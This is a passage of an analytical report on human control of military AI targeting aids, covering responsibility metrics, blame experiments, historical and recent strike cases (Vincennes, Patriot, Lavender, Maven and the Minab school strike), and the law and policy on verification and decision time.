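Sixteen of those 30 returned to their first answer. The cadets gave reasons for their choices, such as a duty to protect or the number of deaths, so being able to explain a decision does not show that a person reached it independently. However, the experiment had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again.

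A small human share of the decision doesn't prove that the operator was passive. Suppose the software makes no mistakes for a month, and one operator phones to check every vehicle while a colleague confirms everything the software flags without looking. Both have a share of zero, because the formula counts only what a person adds to the machine's answer, and that month there was nothing to add. To tell the two operators apart, someone would have to insert wrong labels and see who caught them.

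The result also depends on which cases are counted, so an army could choose the count that gives a more reassuring figure. In Douer and Meyer's weapon, the person may attack something the machine has not flagged, but the truck operator can only reject what it has flagged. If she rejects 5 percent of flagged vehicles in the valley where 40 percent are hostile, her share is about 13 percent of the decisions on all vehicles. Counting only the vehicles on her screen would make her share 100 percent, because the machine labels all of them "hostile" and its output therefore doesn't help predict which ones she will reject.

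The share is an average over many cases, so it is a poor guide to any one strike. For single events, Douer and Meyer describe an alternative by Chockler and Halpern, who score a person's responsibility as 1/(N+1). N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what others did, needed to make the person's action decisive. The battery in the truck case fires only if the operator confirms, so her action is already decisive, N is zero and she scores 1, however strongly the software influenced her. If two officers had both confirmed and either confirmation would have been enough, each would score one half. Douer and Meyer find this approach of limited use for designing systems because it ignores probabilities and looks back at one known outcome, though an inquiry into a single strike also has one known outcome to examine.

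Neither score determines who deserves blame. *When Doctors and AI Interact* bases moral responsibility on whether a person could have acted otherwise. On that view, an operator with five minutes and a working radio who confirms every red frame deserves a lot of blame, although her causal share is zero. The operator with the slow radio may have the same share and deserve much less blame. Douer and Meyer assume only that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility, not that it is enough.

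### Who feels responsible, and who gets the blame

Douer and Meyer point out that designers often keep a person in the loop to deal with the unexpected, even when she has no means of doing so. If the system then fails, she takes the blame as a "moral crumple zone".

Douer and Meyer describe two ways an operator can be left with little real share in a decision. In the first, an organisation gives her the job without the authority to do it. The second is harder to spot because it doesn't show on an organisation chart. She has full authority to override the machine, but it is so much better informed that her choices almost never change the outcome. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the human's share before a system enters service, so that designers can give the operator a more meaningful task or regulators can see that her approval is a formality. They also worry that some people in such a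 role will lose interest, and that others will interfere more than they should in order to feel useful.

People seem ready to blame the human when a human-AI team makes a mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 1,801 people read about a two-member team that handled bank loans. An audit found the team at fault, for instance for discriminating against applicants, but the story didn't show which member had caused the problem. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave the human 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI than when it was another person.

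This happened whether participants imagined themselves in the job or judged somebody else, and whether the harm was serious or only a filing error. The human's apparently greater freedom to choose explained a little under half of the difference in the experiment that measured it. Beliefs about the AI's mental abilities did not explain the effect. Nyilasy and colleagues see some benefit, since someone at least accepts responsibility, but also a risk of unfair blame. Their participants were reading about loans, and their answers did not affect anyone's career.

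Soldiers deciding whether to launch simulated attacks felt somewhat less responsible when an AI advised them. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, had 36 Belgian cadets and officers play drone operators. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack groups of enemies, sometimes with civilians or vital infrastructure nearby. After seeing the outcome of each decision, they rated their responsibility for it from −100 to 100. The average fell from 75.2 without AI advice to 69.1 with it, and from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4.

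These are small drops on a 200-point scale, and the participants still felt largely responsible. The researchers report that neither the AI nor the time limit affected how often participants attacked, so people's sense of responsibility may shift while their decisions stay much the same. In the same group's *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), participants also said they felt less responsible with AI. But an indirect measure of their sense of control rose in morally difficult cases, so what people say about their responsibility may not capture everything they feel.

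The Belgian and the bank results could both be true of the same operator, because the studies made different comparisons. Salatino and colleagues compared deciding with an AI to deciding alone, just after the participant's own decision. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human partner, after an audit had found a mistake. An operator might feel a little less responsible as she confirms the truck, and then take more of the blame at the inquiry than if a human analyst had drawn the red frame. That would be a poor arrangement, because she needs to feel responsible before the battery fires.

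Students' ratings of their own contribution in Douer and Meyer's study closely followed the measured shares, but their opinion of the aid influenced those ratings more than their actual contribution did. An operator who had heard only praise for a program might therefore underrate her own part in its decisions.

The wording of a report can also shift blame. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes an experiment in which Petersen and Almor presented an AI that had caused harm either as an adviser ("Dr. AI advised") or as a tool that someone used. The wording changed how people assigned responsibility, especially people with little experience of such systems. Readers may therefore assign blame differently if an investigator writes that "the system nominated the truck" rather than "the targeting cell used the system to nominate the truck".

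### A simulation of trust, authority and workload

The calculations so far treat trust and skill as fixed. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) run a computer simulation of a proportionality assessment in which both change minute by minute. In a proportionality assessment, planners weigh the civilian harm they expect from an attack against its military advantage. The invented attack, a cyber operation, would switch off a coastal city's air defences for an hour, but could also cut hospital data links and disrupt shipping control. A planner and an AI have one hour to assess it.

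The simulation tracks six quantities: the planner's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared picture of the situation (S), the planner's trust in the AI (T), the AI's authority (U) and the planner's mental workload (C). Each has an equation for how fast it changes. For authority it is

$$\dot U = k_1T+k_2S-k_3\sigma$$

where σ is the uncertainty of the surroundings. Maathuis and Cools set the weights at 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, and start with trust at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. At the outset the last two terms cancel out, at 0.0875 each, and authority grows at a rate of 0.18 because of trust alone.

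For the first half hour, the planner and the AI learn from each other, trust improves, and the AI gains authority. Then trust collapses faster than the oversight rules can reduce the AI's authority, though that soon falls too. The overall score, which weighs military advantage against civilian harm, is positive for only 44 percent of the hour, or about 26 minutes. Maathuis and Cools conclude that the planners should delay the attack, change it or call it off.

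No people took part, and Maathuis and Cools chose the scenario's starting values and weights rather than measuring them. The equation for authority already reduces the AI's authority under uncertainty, so the model was almost certain to show this. Maathuis and Cools count the result in the model's favour, as one example of it matching what doctrine predicts.

Some of the other assumptions are odd. Military advantage in the simulation depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so the attack becomes less worthwhile when the planner stops trusting the software, although the air defences are the same. This helps to push the score below zero. The equation for workload is

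$$\dot C=\theta_1\,TR-\theta_2(1-U)$$

where TR is the rate at which tasks arrive and 1−U is the part of the work that the planner still does by hand. As printed, the planner's workload falls faster the more of the work is manual, which is the opposite of the relief from automation that the text describes.

The 44 percent figure is therefore no guide to how long a real planning team could rely on an AI. The simulation is more useful for identifying what to measure. Researchers could give real planners the same one-hour exercise, record their trust and workload every few minutes, and see whether trust does collapse before anyone thinks to take authority back from the machine.

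## What have accidents and recent wars shown?

In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner that they believed was diving towards them, although their ship's computer correctly tracked it climbing. In 2003 American missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft that their system had wrongly classified as missiles. The 1988 accident suggests that operators should trust machines more, but the 2003 accidents suggest the opposite. The wars since 2023 are harder to interpret because armies have published little about how their staffs use decision aids.

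### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The best evidence is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), because Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team could compare the tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system with what the crew remembered.

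| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by crew members |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, about 12,950 feet when the ship fired | Descending, about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Mode III, which airliners use | Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Course | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor | Leaving its route to attack |

The label "F-14" came from a person. Early in the flight, an operator's separate identification device picked up a Mode II signal once. The investigators thought it might have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the device kept covering the area around the airport until someone changed its range setting by hand. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague typed "F-14" beside the contact on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers watched. Nothing on those screens showed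 that the label was based on a single unconfirmed reading.

The large screens had room for a typed label of 24 characters but could not show altitude in real time. Officers had to check altitude on a small read-out on their own consoles. Shortly before the ship fired, a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his read-out would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the read-out in front of him. He later testified that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

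When the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, he had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds, while also directing the gunfight. The first false report that the aircraft was descending had come only 20 to 30 seconds earlier. One officer had called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, but nobody followed it up.

The official record supports only part of Kahn and colleagues' account of the accident as algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify a type of aircraft. It supplied the correct altitude, speed and signal, and left the identification to people. The officers trusted colleagues who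 were misreporting what the machine showed, rather than weighing the correct data and rejecting them.

Why the crew thought the aircraft was descending remains in dispute. Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress misperceive data that contradict what they expect. *The Fog of War*, a later account from the Naval History and Heritage Command, instead attributes the error to a reused track number. The computer changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131 and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet, so when Rogers asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet. The 1988 timeline gives this some support. An operator briefly selected 4474 about two minutes before the missiles hit, when the jet was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew reported. But the jet was then at 11,900 feet, which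 does not explain the 7,800 feet that several of them remembered.

If the later account is right, better-calibrated trust in Aegis would not have been enough, because the officers also needed a track number that kept referring to the same aircraft. Crowe recommended studying a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

The commanders who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist of US Central Command thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and had not answered repeated warnings. Fogarty himself thought Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information from the ship's system.

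The crew's expectations also depended on what they compared the aircraft with. In the previous month, American ships in the region had made 150 radio challenges to aircraft, including 125 to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Judged by that record, a challenged aircraft was very probably military. But ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, and at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one of the region's control centres in a single week that July. As in the two valleys, the right interpretation of the same signal depended on how common threats were.

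The nearby frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the captain of the Sides correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner but did not send his assessment to Rogers on the Vincennes, because he assumed that Aegis gave the cruiser a better picture than his own.

Crowe's first public statements repeated several of the crew's mistakes. He said that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out these errors once Fogarty's report appeared. Without the tapes, Crowe's statements might have remained the accepted account.

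### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects and can fire automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported that the Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They checked for a friendly identification signal, received none, and fired.

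The board thought that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It also found that Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered missile types from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

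On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after mistaking the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre writes that an officer had ordered the launchers from standby to ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired without anyone making a separate decision to shoot. The crew needed to understand both how accurate the system was and what it would do next.

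A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The task force considered this suitable for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one flight in a thousand for a ballistic missile, it would have given 41 false warnings and nine correct ones, so only 18 percent of its warnings would have been right. At one mistake in ten thousand flights, about 69 percent would have been right.

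These were errors of commission, but it is harder to judge how biased the crews were. Someone with a minute to decide, no other source of information and no knowledge of the false alarm rate has some reason to believe a missile warning. Much of the excessive trust was built into the training and the automatic settings, which other people had chosen.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the Israeli military used a decision aid called Gospel, which recommended buildings to attack, and another called Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported in April 2024, based on interviews with six intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target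 before approving an attack, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

According to reporting summarised in Keating (2026), *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, even though the system was wrong up to 10 percent of the time. If a tenth of the 37,000 people it marked were marked wrongly, that would be 3,700 people. Checking whether the target was a man could not save a male civilian whom Lavender had mistaken for a militant.

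One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. If each name took 30 minutes, ten reviewers working eight hours a day would need about 231 days. At that pace, an army that wanted to attack people on the list within weeks would have needed many more reviewers or far fewer names.

The Israeli military denied the account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also consider the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". They cite a Washington Post investigation from December 2024 and conclude that Lavender's use instead reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

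This would make the threshold the problem, rather than the 20 seconds the reviewer spends on each name. One of +972's sources likewise said that the number of targets depended on the threshold the army set for counting someone as a Hamas operative. If a commander lowers the threshold, even a careful reviewer will approve people marked on weaker evidence. More time for each name would then help only if the reviewer could also apply a stricter standard.

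Outsiders can't easily decide between these accounts because, as Nadibaidze and colleagues caution, it is difficult to identify a decision aid's precise role in a particular use of force without privileged access. Investigators would need Lavender's logs, the thresholds used on each date, and a record of what reviewers checked and rejected to settle the dispute.

### Maven in the 2026 war with Iran

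The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. According to Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, the system ran Anthropic's AI model Claude and helped to generate and prioritise targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that more than 1,000 targets were attacked in the first 24 hours.

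Under the caseload formula, reviewing 1,000 cases for 30 minutes each takes 500 hours. That would require about 21 people working for 24 hours without a break, or about 63 working eight-hour shifts. This is a small number for the American military, so the pace of the attack does not by itself prove that anyone rushed the reviews. But the formula counts only one review per target, and several people may have to examine the intelligence, the choice of weapon and the likely harm to civilians.

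A force may not assign that many people. Kahn and colleagues cite research on an American corps that used Maven before the war. Its targeting cell of 20 people performed about as well as one that used more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The first day was also exceptional. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. If each review took 30 minutes, about seven people working around the clock could have reviewed that many.

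Staff may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed ones it has already identified. A headquarters or radar station could have been on a target list for years. Its reviewers might have had plenty of time, but their conclusions could have been out of date by the time of the attack.

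Maven's accuracy is also hard to judge from the published figures. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. These figures predate the war and measure how well the software recognised objects in images, not how often it was wrong about what happened inside a building.

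Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Summers adds that targeting staff must consider more than the law. In British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether the force should carry it out. Software that finds targets faster gives both advisers more cases to review.

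### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, near a military compound. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. ProPublica reported that President Trump blamed Iran on 7 March without giving evidence. The next day, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of an American-made Tomahawk missile striking next to the school.

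Most explanations since then have concerned information about the target. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* describes a New York Times report that the military's inquiry would probably blame outdated data. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. It also describes flaws in the target database and delays in replacing it. According to Semafor, even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

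If these reports are right, the age of the data and the list of missing checks were the most important items in the record, and a confidence score for recognising the building would have been of little use. The software could have correctly matched the coordinates to an entry on the target list even though the entry was wrong. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public maps and send any conflicts to a person. Such a check could have used information that was already public.

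AI's role is disputed. Semafor's sources blamed people, not the software. Bloomberg later described an unreleased Pentagon review that listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts, according to a summary of its investigation, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The summary's headline is stronger than these findings because it names only AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

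The first two accounts are compatible. If commanders cut the staff who protect civilians and expected software to do part of their work, relying on the software was a human mistake, even if it worked as designed. Keating reports that Palantir has since changed the system to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This could catch some outdated entries, but a reviewer who knows the software has already checked the data may look at it less closely.

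In March, US Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had played a role in the school strike, because the investigation was still open. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). According to Crust News (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the review had been nearly finished for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, so nobody outside the government can check what Maven displayed about the school or how long anyone spent reviewing it.

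### A false report about a Chinese ship

A decision aid can also mislead people who don't use it themselves. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that during the war with Iran the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Officials believed the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme because of an "entirely false" report by an intelligence analyst who had used AI and misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, and one of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

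This may be a textbook case of automation bias, as Keating says, but CNN did not establish how the analyst had used AI or how the error was discovered. The AI may have invented the cargo, or the analyst may have misread a correct answer. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its sources.

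The incident also shows that training operators to interpret a confidence score has limits, because an officer planning the boarding would have received an analyst's conclusion, not the AI's output. Unless the analyst recorded which parts came from AI and what supported them, later readers would have judged the report by how much they trusted the analyst. The adviser on the Vincennes made a similar mistake when he trusted a colleague's voice instead of the read-out in front of him.

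Two days before CNN's report, witnesses at a hearing in Washington warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The case of the Chinese ship fits their warning, since people apparently approved each step of the preparations. It ended better than the other cases because there was still time to find the mistake before anyone boarded the ship.

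### Why single cases cannot show cause

The cases implicate trust, time and information to different degrees.

| Case | Trust | Time | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Officers relied on colleagues instead of their own read-outs | Less than four minutes for the captain | No altitude on the large screens, and possibly a reused track number |
| Patriot (Tornado) | The army had trained crews to trust the classification | About one minute | A missile symbol, with no wider air picture |
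| Lavender | Reported approval with little checking, which the military denies | About 20 seconds by some accounts, which others dispute | A score with a threshold that commanders could move |
| Minab | Reported overreliance on AI | Not known for this target | Old data and an overlooked note |
| Chinese ship | Officials believed a false report | Enough to discover the error | The AI's part in the report is unclear |

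If the press reports about Minab are right, information is the only factor that plainly went wrong in both the Vincennes and the Minab cases. But showing that a factor went wrong does not show that it caused the outcome. To show that, an investigator would have to know what the same people would have done with a better screen or another five minutes. In the Vincennes case, even with complete recordings and sworn testimony, Crist and Crowe disagreed about whether a correct altitude would have stopped Rogers from firing.

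The Sides offers a rare comparison with the Vincennes, since its crew tracked the same aircraft that morning and its captain judged it correctly. But the Sides was not in the gunfight, the aircraft was not flying towards it, and its captain didn't have to decide whether to fire. The comparison therefore can't show whether stress, the display or the "F-14" label explains why the two captains judged the aircraft differently.

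Investigators also tend to study disasters. If an operator rejects a machine's wrong label and a farmer drives home safely, there may be no inquiry and no record of the error. A few rescues do become famous, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged in 1983 that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. People can cite Petrov to argue for human judgement or the Vincennes to argue against it, but neither case shows how often people improve on a machine's answer.

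*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, two years before the Pentagon started Project Maven, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021. These precedents show that old or mistaken intelligence can lead to civilian deaths without Maven, though they don't rule out that the software contributed at Minab.

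Comparing many strikes is more informative than studying one. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the early use of AI for American targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This is evidence against the claim that such software necessarily makes strikes safer. The software may not have caused the increase, however, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare strikes made with and without AI under the same rules, and to know which targets the staff had rejected.

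## What do law and policy require, and how can it be tested?

The law of armed conflict requires people to do what is feasible before they confirm a target, but it sets no minimum time for the decision or number of sources an operator must consult. Lawyers disagree about what "feasible" means when a force is short of time because of its own choices. Newer policy texts address automation bias and decision time more directly, but most are not legally binding.

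### Verification, precautions and proportionality

The main treaty on attacks is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

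The rule of proportionality also forbids attacking a genuine military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected. Lawyers usually call this the reasonable commander standard. It rules out hindsight but takes account of what people could have found out. If a family had climbed into the truck after the drone took its pictures, their deaths alone would not show that the operator had broken the law. Her position would be worse if she had not made a forty-second radio call that would have told her about them.

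None of these rules mentions trust in machines, but the duty to verify limits how far an operator may rely on one. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies this duty to decision aids. It accepts that commanders may use such software, which may help them assess information from all available sources, as they are required to do. But it considers that relying solely on one output to decide whether something is a lawful target "is unlikely to satisfy this obligation". On that reading, an operator who confirmed the truck only because of the red frame would probably have failed to verify it, even if the truck turned out to be hostile.

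The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but does not define how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the protocol, it stated that the rule applies only when substantial doubt remains after an assessment. A corrected probability of 35 percent that the truck is hostile would leave substantial doubt on almost any reading.

The law therefore doesn't guarantee the operator a minimum amount of time or information, but it restricts what she may do without enough of either. If the label leaves serious doubt and she cannot check it within her minute, she has to let the truck go.

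The protocol binds the states that have joined it, including Britain and Germany but not the United States, Israel or Turkey. The ICRC regards the duties to take precautions and respect proportionality as customary law, which binds every state. The US military's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions.

### When a force creates its own shortage of time

Some treaties on particular weapons define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible, taking into account all circumstances ruling at the time". Those circumstances include military as well as humanitarian considerations. The disagreement is over whether a force may count circumstances it created itself.

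Some lawyers focus on the operator who makes the decision. She has one minute, and a court could hardly ask what she would have done with six. Commanders also must divide a limited number of drones and analysts among many tasks, and a quick attack may save their own soldiers. Other lawyers focus on the planners, who are also covered by Article 57. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. The staff who held the footage for almost six minutes had no deadline when they set up their procedure, and neither did the commander who assigned one reviewer to sixty cases an hour.

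A committee examined NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000) says that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. But it also says that commanders and aircrew need some discretion over which resources to use.

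The committee also considered an attack on a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. A passenger train reached the bridge while the first bomb was in flight, and the crew failed to recognise it in the very short time they had. They then attacked the bridge again with the train still on it. The committee found too little basis to investigate the first bomb. It was divided over whether the crew had been reckless with the second, but recommended no investigation of that either. The bridge was a fixed target, so the crew could probably have waited before the second attack.

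The two views are easier to reconcile if a court judges each person according to how much time they had, which is a minute for the operator and perhaps months for whoever designed the procedure. Feasibility also depends on cost. Forwarding footage in fifty seconds would cost almost nothing, so staff would find it hard to argue that it wasn't feasible. Keeping a second drone over every farm track would be very expensive, and the law probably does not require it. Limiting each reviewer's caseload falls somewhere between. The ICRC points to US Army guidance that recognises "tactical patience", a deliberate reduction in tempo, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. An army that teaches this technique can't easily claim that slowing down is never practicable.

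### What the policy texts say

Four texts deal with trust, time or information in more detail. The US Department of Defense rewrote Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in January 2023. Later that year the United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI, which dozens of other states endorsed. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons produced a draft in December 2025, and the ICRC has published its position on decision aids.

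| Text | Trust | Time | Information | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The weapon must finish within the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask | Interface "readily understandable to trained operators" | Binds the US military; a later government can change it |
| Political Declaration | Training "to mitigate the risk of automation bias" | No decision time | Documentation that defence personnel can audit | None |
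| GGE on LAWS draft | "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias" | People can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner" | "Understandable human-machine interfaces" | None |
| ICRC position | Users can "understand and challenge" outputs | "sufficient time and space" for deliberation | Cross-checks against another source | None |

Of the four, only the directive is binding, and it governs weapon systems. It does not cover a program that only draws red frames for an operator, unless the program is part of a weapon. The declaration and the ICRC's position do cover such software, but neither is legally binding.

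The GGE on LAWS draft would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. However, its clauses on automation bias, training and interfaces only set out what states "should" do.

None of the texts specifies a minimum decision time. A commander who allowed twenty seconds per target could call this "sufficient", and nothing in the wording would prove otherwise. There is a reason for the vagueness, since a five-minute minimum would be sensible for a planned strike but useless against a missile. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction. It normally requires senior officials to review a new autonomous weapon, but exempts certain supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against attacks that leave very little time to respond.

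The EU's AI Act sets more specific rules for civilian software. Providers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias. When such a system identifies someone remotely by face or another physical feature, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes, so European police may face stricter rules about a face match than an army does about a target.

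The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) does not fill this gap. The white paper collects the views of experts from industry, universities and defence ministries, and describes its approach as "food for thought". It includes requirements on human factors and recommends more run-time assurance, so that systems are checked during use as well as before it. Ministries may use the paper as a reference, but it imposes no duties on them.

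A member of the German parliament recently asked its research service when a person's involvement in a decision counts as control that is effective in practice and sufficient in law. The Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) organises its answer around five criteria: understanding of the system, predictability, monitoring, effective means of intervention and attribution of responsibility. It also states that people can do some of the legal weighing before an attack, but raises legal and ethical concerns about decisions that depend on the situation at the time.

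### What states agreed in Geneva in 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) welcomes the report's statement that human control and judgement are necessary for compliance with the law. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final version dropped every reference to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as references to design and development.

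With these cuts, nobody has to establish a system's reliability or record decisions, so operators can't calibrate their trust in the system and inquiries can't trace what was decided. Only weeks earlier, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the requirements on predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful.

The same paper recommended that states restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A weapon that relied on the earlier information would attack civilians. The restriction would avoid this problem of old data by excluding targets whose status can change between the decision and the strike. Earlier drafts had included the restriction, but the July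 draft did not.

States also interpreted the surviving wording differently. Turkey stated, in the United Nations transcript of the September meeting, that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control. A few days later, Russia said that each state should decide the forms and methods of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained in the same discussion that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

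The report's definition of an autonomous weapon may cover more systems than its rules on control suggest. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it as covering weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Under the looser wording, analysis software that feeds a weapon through a network might count as part of it, and states might then have to review that software's legality. The chair stated that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. By that logic, the truck software and the gun battery could fall within the definition if they had a mode that bypassed the operator, even while she was confirming each target.

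In November the convention's parties met to decide what to do with the report. By September, 70 of the 128 parties supported negotiations on binding rules, according to figures from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots cited by Human Rights Watch, but the convention works by consensus. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the meeting ended with a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. That account stresses Russian objections, whereas Jurist attributes the outcome to both the United States and Russia. Existing law therefore still sets the duties in an attack, and each force still has to decide for itself how much time or information is enough.

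### Testing whether an operator can catch a mistake

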